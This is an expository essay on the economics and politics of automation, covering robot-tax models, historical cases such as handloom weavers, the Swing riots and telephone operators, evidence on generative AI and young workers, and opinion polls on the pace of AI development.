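In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) work out the best robot tax for a government that can tax income but must use the same tax schedule for every occupation. A robot tax helps because robots widen wage inequality. With fewer robots, pay before tax is less unequal, so the income tax doesn't have to redistribute as much.

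Their formula requires only a few measurements, chiefly how robots change wages at each level of the pay scale. They took these wage effects from a study of American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 and calculated a tax of 4.28% on the price of a robot. Other assumptions gave taxes from 3.8% to 6.4%. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the published version gives a lower range, 1% to 3.7%. Werning told him that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

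The tax in their model also falls as robots get better. Robots increase inequality, but once an economy has many of them, each additional one changes relative wages less. In an earlier draft, Costinot and Werning (2018) find that technological progress is "always welcome" even though the government's tax tools are limited. These results assume competitive labour markets and an economy that has already adjusted, so they leave out the years someone may spend looking for another job or retraining.

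*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) focuses on those years. In its model, workers displaced by machines move slowly to other occupations, may be unemployed for a while, and earn less when they arrive because some of their skills don't transfer. They expect their income to recover, so they want to borrow, but they can't borrow enough. A firm weighing the costs and profits of automation doesn't consider that its workers lose income when they most need it. Firms therefore automate too fast, and even a government that doesn't care about inequality can improve efficiency by slowing them down.

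When they fit the model to American data, the best policy is a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. In the 2022 draft it was 4%, so the case for some delay looks more reliable than any estimate of how much it would help. They calculate that the government would have to pay the average affected worker about $20,000 to help them as much as the tax does.

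*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) reaches a similar timetable with a different argument. Today's routine workers are too far into their careers to switch to other work, so the paper proposes taxing robots until those workers retire.

Governments could also influence which machines people invent. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when governments should steer innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour. They first assume that the government can't redistribute income at all, then let it do so at a cost. Steering is more useful when the safety net is worse. In one of their examples, robots and workers are interchangeable, so nobody can earn more than a robot costs, and a robot tax raises wages by the amount of the tax. They don't recommend a rate, but in general the tax on an innovation should be higher the more it lowers wages and the poorer the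 people who earn them. If technology keeps reducing the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but eventually it becomes less useful and the government should rely more on redistribution.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, support a much larger tax. They argue that laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the industry. Suppose a worker costs £100 and AI can do the same job for £30. If the worker recovers only 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, the layoff costs the industry £35 in sales. A firm with many rivals loses very little of this itself, so it keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task would cost the full £70 it saves. If the firms could act together, they would stop when that cost reached £35. With these numbers, they automate twice as much as is good for them, and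 even the owners lose. A tax of £35 per task, which is more than the AI itself costs, would correct this.

These numbers are illustrations, whereas Costinot and Werning estimated theirs from data, so the two taxes are not directly comparable. The result also depends on the lost spending not coming back. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem remains when owners spend some of it, but their model covers only one industry, and money that leaves it can create jobs in another. This is the compensation argument again, and their case is weaker the better that compensation works.

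Taxing automation is also hard in practice. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes the objection that such taxes are difficult to define and administer. A robot arm is fairly easy to identify, but it is less clear whether accounting software replaces a clerk or helps her. Governments have mostly tried narrower measures. South Korea cut its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada imposed an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. Beraja and Zorzi point out that the American tax system currently favours automation, so removing that advantage could go some way towards their policy.

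### When each side is right about wages

Optimists are most likely to be right that machines raise wages when the machines are far cheaper than the people they replace, as the spinning machines were. Wages are also more likely to rise if the automated industry or related industries can sell much more and need people to do it, if investors can supply plenty of new capital, and if new tasks appear that people do better than machines. If new tasks appear quickly enough, wages can rise even when the machines save little money. Even under these conditions, workers whose skills are useful only in the trade that has just disappeared may not benefit.

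A machine is most likely to lower wages, as the Luddites claimed, when it replaces a lot of labour but saves its owner only a little, or when it replaces a skill that is worth little elsewhere. The second condition applied to the croppers, whatever was happening to the average wage in Britain. For the Nottinghamshire knitters, bargaining power mattered more than how many tasks a machine could do.

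Both claims depend heavily on how quickly displaced workers find comparable work, and these models mostly take that speed as given. Beraja and Zorzi set it using American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas choose an illustrative figure for the share of lost income that workers replace.

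## Measured effects of machines on workers, from threshing to AI

Economists can roughly measure how displaced workers fare by comparing places that got a machine early with places that got it late, or by following the same people from one census to the next. Most of these studies find that a machine can destroy a trade without reducing employment overall, because new workers go into other jobs. The people already in the trade tend to do much worse, and some never recover.

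### Handloom weavers

The classic example of a ruined trade is handloom weaving in the English cotton industry, for which Acemoglu and Johnson collected the surviving figures. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, cheap machine-spun yarn kept weavers in demand, and a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8 shillings and threepence in 1820, a drop of more than half after allowing for prices.

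In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average of the four amounts fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 around 1820. By the 1830s many weavers were working fourteen hours a day or more, six days a week, and still earning less.

Few weavers left the trade. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to about 240,000 in 1820, and there were still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. The historian David Landes attributed this partly to obstinacy, because many weavers hated the idea of factory discipline. A shortage of other work was probably a bigger reason. Cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820 and paid about 10 shillings a week, which bought slightly less than it had in 1806.

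The power loom explains only part of the collapse in hand weavers' pay before 1820. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, far too few to replace most hand weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the high wages of the 1790s attracted thousands of people, which would have pushed pay down even without power looms. The evidence that power looms lowered pay is stronger after 1820. A hand weaver's weekly pay had fallen to 6 shillings and threepence by 1830, and Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

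The wage figures are also rough. Employers paid by the piece, so weekly earnings depended on how hard each person worked, and weavers asking Parliament for help had a reason to exaggerate. But witnesses unsympathetic to the weavers described the same decline.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Before threshing machines, farm labourers beat the grain loose by hand, which could provide up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five. In 1830 labourers in southern and eastern England began burning farm property and smashing the machines, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Historians have blamed the machines, the bad harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France.

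Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched them to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

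This comparison can mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used a natural experiment, which relies on an accident of history or geography to separate a technology's effect from other causes. Early threshing machines were worth using only on wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots. The two kinds of parish had similar population density, poor relief and numbers of farm workers. They also had similar amounts of unrest before 1830, which makes it more likely that the machines caused the difference in riots.

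The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots. The soil method gives about 6.5, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. Much of the gap probably comes from machines that nobody advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If newspapers advertised only one machine in nine, the 6.5 riots came from about nine machines, or less than one riot per machine. The method also assumes that light soil led to riots only through the machines, but wheat-growing parishes may have had other grievances in 1830.

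The paper gives winter unemployment as 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but its table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%. The smaller figures are probably the rise in unemployment between summer and winter, which averaged 5.5 percentage points. If so, threshing machines increased that rise by about two percentage points.

In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on half the sample and they had to use the simple comparison. The obvious explanation is that workers were less likely to riot if they could leave for another job.

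A 2017 draft of the paper also claimed that places with riots adopted fewer machines and produced fewer patents for decades afterwards. The main text of the published article omits this, so the claim is poor support for Hobsbawm's view that the Swing rioters were the most successful machine breakers. He may still be right about the first few years.

### Telephone operators

Twentieth-century records are good enough for researchers to follow individual workers. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, most of whom were young women. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. It converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just converted with cities that hadn't.

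Most telephone operators' jobs disappeared soon after a city switched to automatic exchanges. Young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices hired more typists and secretaries, and restaurants and other services hired more workers. But ten years later, the women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women in other cities to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation.

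This is probably the clearest evidence that a whole labour market can recover while the displaced workers do not. It comes from one occupation, though, and operators were unusually young and often left the job within a few years anyway. A similar change would probably be harder on middle-aged workers with families to support.

### Industrial robots

Costinot and Werning based their estimate of the best robot tax on Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which studies local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. An area with many car plants, for example, was much more exposed to robots than one with many hospitals. To separate the effect of robots from other problems in American industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure using the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe.

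Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. America added about one robot per thousand workers over the period they studied, so the national effect was fairly small, but the losses fell mostly on a few manufacturing regions. Comparing regions can't detect gains that reach all of them, such as cheaper cars, so they had to estimate those gains with a model.

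The results were different in Germany, which used many more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), found that regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014 but gained about as many in business services. Most workers already in the factories stayed with their employer, often in a different job at the same plant. The fall in manufacturing jobs came entirely from firms hiring fewer young people.

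When a trade shrinks, the workers already in it suffer most if employers can easily dismiss them, as AT&T could. If they have strong protection, as in Germany, the losses fall instead on young people who would have entered the trade and now have to look elsewhere. This is usually less painful, because young people have not yet spent years on skills that they might lose.

### New work and the long run

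Over the long run, machines have not left a shortage of work. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three co-authors used lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has updated since the 1930s to estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. The lists are an imperfect guide, because some added titles, such as "sommelier", describe work that already existed. But most additions, such as "wind turbine technician", do reflect new work.

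Autor and his co-authors also matched patents to occupations. They found that inventions that help people do their work led to new kinds of jobs, while inventions that replace people did not. This fits the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-wage factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Workers without a degree have therefore found fewer good jobs to move into.

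Living standards are the optimists' strongest evidence. Pay has risen many times over since 1800 in every country that industrialised, and no country has become rich without machines. But British workers waited decades for substantial gains. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work in 1800 would have been near the end of their working life before wages rose much. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

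Other estimates are less gloomy. Acemoglu and Johnson compare four ways of measuring real wage growth between 1770 and 1833, with results from 8% to 40%. Even 40% is only about half a per cent a year, and handloom weavers' pay was collapsing while the average rose. Historians agree much more about the fall in weavers' pay than about the average.

It is also hard to say how much of the later rise in wages came from the machines alone. During the same decades workers gained the vote and the right to form unions, and the state built sewers and schools. So it doesn't follow from Engels' pause that machines were bad for workers, or from the rise after 1840 that wages would have risen whatever governments did.

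Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared the extra profits of American businesses with the growth in their productivity from 1948 to 2001. He found that customers got most of the rest of the value through lower prices, but his calculation similarly doesn't subtract the wages that displaced workers lost.

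An optimist can therefore be right that machines raise average wages over a century, even if a Luddite is right that they will leave him worse off for the next thirty years. The croppers and weavers could not use the higher wages their grandchildren would earn to make up for their own losses.

### AI and young workers in America

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

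The study found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

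Firms reduced the number of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI mostly by hiring fewer people, as German manufacturers did when they adopted robots. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Base pay has hardly been affected. Employment of young workers in less exposed jobs grew enough to make up most of the difference, so the total number of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, though the number of workers in every older age group rose.

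It is much harder to say whether AI caused this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to move office jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether such changes could explain the gap. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

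| What the estimate allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for interest rates and remote work barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms doesn't remove it. Allowing for education halves it, and allowing for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves data compatible with no gap. One reading is that something else has reduced the demand for young graduates, and the fall is wrongly attributed to AI because graduates tend to do jobs exposed to it. The other is that AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. Occupational data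 can't easily separate the two.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its chatbot, Claude, hand over a task or work through it with the chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but generally did not fall where they mostly work with the chatbot. Among workers over 40, employment rose slightly faster in occupations where users mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce either pattern.

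However, jobs more and less exposed to AI were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. That caution seems right. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows whether that share is a quarter or most of it.

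### Evidence from other countries

*Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, found much the same pattern in France. It combined records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell between November 2022 and March 2026 by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

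Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Firms have fewer posts to fill when fewer staff leave, so part of the fall in hiring may come from workers being afraid to change jobs. Whatever the cause, young people looking for a first job have fewer openings. The total number of staff at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from that at other firms.

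There are stronger signs of displacement in computer programming. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at the French statistics office INSEE, found that programming employment had been declining for two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produced was rising. A drop in demand for software would have reduced output too. The decline in employment again mostly affected young people entering the industry.

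In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Young Canadians also had more trouble finding work in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy for beginners in general. Canada and the United States may really differ, or the American gap may partly reflect the ADP sample. But researchers using other data have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research.

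Surveys of firms give mixed evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms early in the year. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains, and firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In a survey of the whole euro area, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected to add more jobs. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, in which case the second result is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

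The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. Time is the harder problem. Feigenbaum and Gross could find out what happened to the telephone operators only because census records showed where the women were ten years later. Payroll data cover people who have jobs, so they omit the young people whom these firms did not hire. No study has yet followed those people long enough to show whether they found something as good.

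## Surveys of who wants technology slowed or sped up

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. AI researchers are much less worried about job losses.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that Pew ran in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts by listing people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

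| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The experts were far more hopeful than everyone else, but almost as worried about weak regulation. So someone can be optimistic about AI without wanting it developed faster with less oversight.

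Experts know more about AI, which may explain some of the gap, but they also chose to work on it and mostly expect to gain from it. Knowledge can't explain it all, because 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and only 36% of the female experts did. The figures describe only the experts who answered, since there is no reliable count of AI experts that Pew could have used to correct the sample.

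Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a panel in which experts consistently predicted faster AI progress than the public did. The experts expected AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. This suggests that the public's fear of AI doesn't come from an exaggerated idea of what AI can do.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In February 2026 Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% weren't sure. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Majorities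 of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was moving too fast.

Since 2021, Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by the following summer, and it was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9%. Most of the change in mood happened within about eight months, and the overall figure has hardly moved since, although AI has improved enormously.

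Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than adults overall. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, compared with 39% of all adults. Gottfried and colleagues also found that young adults were the most pessimistic age group.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the reverse among 1,007 likely voters: 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those over 64. The institute, an advocacy group, recruited its sample from web panels that anyone can join, and the young people who join may like technology more than their peers do. Pew and NORC choose respondents at random, so their results on age deserve more trust.

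### What the question offers

Pollsters get very different majorities depending on the alternatives they offer. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey from September 2025, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. The table compares these results with the AI Policy Institute's from June 2026 and with the American answers to an international survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI reproduces.

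| Poll | More cautious option | Support | Other option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | 8 in 10 | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 2 in 10 |
| Verasight | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger | 67% | Oppose the pause | 16% |
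| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | 21% | Mandatory safety standards | 66% |
| Stanford HAI | Protect industries through regulation | 44% | Advance science, medicine and other fields | 53% |

Campaigners could truthfully report that either 63% or 21% of voters want to ban stronger AI, depending on which alternatives the question offered. Most people seem to want AI to continue under strict rules, and they choose a ban only when the alternative is no rules. Verasight didn't offer strict rules as an option, so some of the 67% who supported a pause might also have preferred them.

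Caution wins easily when the question mentions safety. In the Ipsos question, the cautious option was about protecting industries and the other option mentioned medicine, and a small majority of Americans chose innovation. Americans still care about jobs. When NORC asked how important various goals were, without making people choose between them, about 8 in 10 said protecting workers was extremely or very important, roughly the same share as for keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

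Competition with other countries makes some people want faster development. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling effort, asked people about the pace of AI before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. Vigers and Lall found that 79% of Americans think it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most of them must also be among the 80% who would accept slower development to keep safety rules.

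### Other countries

In the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in 2025, 59% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, though 52% also said these products made them nervous. Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, and 31% trust their government to regulate it responsibly, compared with 81% of people in Singapore. The American share was the lowest of any country in the survey, according to Stanford HAI.

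People elsewhere still tend to prefer safety when they have to choose. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked the better one. The proposals varied independently in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each feature mattered.

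People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance.

### Personal loss, distrust or fear

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Occupation, political ideology and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. People who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than others did.

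These results count against the idea that opposition comes mainly from people whose own jobs are at risk, although occupation is a crude guide to that risk. Distrust of companies may still matter. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and people who distrust companies may think AI riskier for that reason. The analysis would then attribute their views to perceived risk rather than distrust.

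Direct threats to people's work do affect their policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution of income.

One reason may be that people want more from a job than its pay. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism rose most steeply for those who valued their work for its purpose,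 company or status. The croppers may have felt something similar, since they stood to lose pride in their craft as well as wages.

Fear of catastrophe is harder to separate from people's other worries. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and they gave up nothing by agreeing with this one. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words why politicians should intervene, many mentioned job losses. The same person can worry about both job losses and catastrophe, like the Minnesota truck driver who talked to Ortutay and Sanders about self-driving trucks and then about *The Terminator*.

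### Automation and votes

People who lose out to automation may not vote against the technology itself. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured exposure to automation by combining the pace of robot adoption in each country with estimates of how easily robots could do each person's likely occupation. More exposed people tended to support radical-right parties more, even after allowing for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

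An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), isolated the effect of robots in much the same way as Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American jobs. It links exposure to robots with a bleaker view of the economy and less satisfaction with government and democracy. Jacobs points out that support for these parties is puzzling if voters care only about money, because many of the parties don't support larger welfare payments. The parties aren't known for wanting fewer robots either. An election result is therefore poor evidence of whether people want a technology slowed, even when the technology influenced the result.

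### The organised groups

Activists on both sides want things that most respondents don't. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, think the growth of technology and intelligence follows from the laws of physics and that people should help it along. Very few Americans think AI is moving too slowly, but those who favour speed are well funded. In August 2025 technology investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation and had more than $100 million in commitments.

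On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The proposal resembles the ban that the AI Policy Institute tested, so the public's view of it probably also depends on the alternative offered.

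Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he worries that China would gain an advantage.

The dispute over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is more local. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49% of Americans oppose building new ones in their area, 31% of them strongly. Residents' concerns include energy costs, and candidates took up the issue in several major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

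Support for a ban also depends on the terms. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included safety requirements and protections for workers. This position is closer to that of the Nottinghamshire knitters, who objected to how employers used frames, than to that of the croppers. Writers who have reclaimed the word "Luddite", such as Brian Merchant, also care mostly about who sets the terms.

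### What people say and what they do

People act on these opinions much less often than they express them. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them a choice of three real petitions about automation and AI. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Of those who signed, 52% chose one that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one.

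Before answering, some respondents read a short pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Reading a short statement can therefore change what people tell pollsters, but none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them slightly less willing.

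Americans have also been using AI more while worrying about it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Using AI and worrying about it can be consistent. A teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments, and she also wants the government to regulate it. Someone may also use a chatbot because her colleagues do and she can't risk falling behind, while wishing that nobody had it.

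A large majority of the public can still be wrong. Only 24% of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed knew that language models work by prediction, and about 12% could say roughly how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers. The experts know more, but they disagree with each other about jobs and, like everyone else, had no way to observe 2044.

Polls are also a poor way to count people who doubt forecasts, because pollsters usually ask what will happen and offer "not sure" as an afterthought. When Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI's effect on society over 20 years would be good or bad, only 13% chose "not sure". When Battiston and colleagues let people describe the effect on jobs in their own words, 30% said they didn't know or gave an answer that fitted no category. Some of them may not have thought about the question, rather than having concluded that nobody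 can know.

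## Predictions about automation and work

Seventy-one percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a forecast people also made about many earlier machines. Some earlier forecasters gave dates, most of which have passed, so anyone can compare their predictions with what happened.

By the late nineteenth century most economists had stopped worrying that machinery would destroy jobs, because living standards were plainly rising. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, take this from the economist Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of the debates. One of Woirol's examples is David Wells, who noticed in 1889 that ordinary people were anxious about jobs but found little evidence that machinery had harmed them. Economists began to worry again during the Great Depression.

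### Keynes and the 1930s

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "a new disease" called technological unemployment, which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people might work fifteen hours a week.

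Keynes's forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold in a century was about right. It sounded bold in a slump, but it required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Keynes thought capital might grow by 2% a year while technical efficiency improved by more than 1%. By the 2010s, income per person in Britain and the United States had more than quadrupled.

The forecast of working hours was badly wrong, though it was close to the trend of the time. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and another century of decline at that rate would have brought it to about 21. American factory workers still work about 40 hours a week.

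Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from the desire to be better off than other people, which may be insatiable. He expected people to stop working long hours once they had satisfied their absolute needs, because they would then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

One common explanation for his mistake is that most people never received their share of the growth. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, and Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, also emphasises inequality. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who could best afford a short week didn't choose one. Mokyr and colleagues cite American data showing that people who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure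 a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. Some of the less educated group's extra leisure came from a lack of work.

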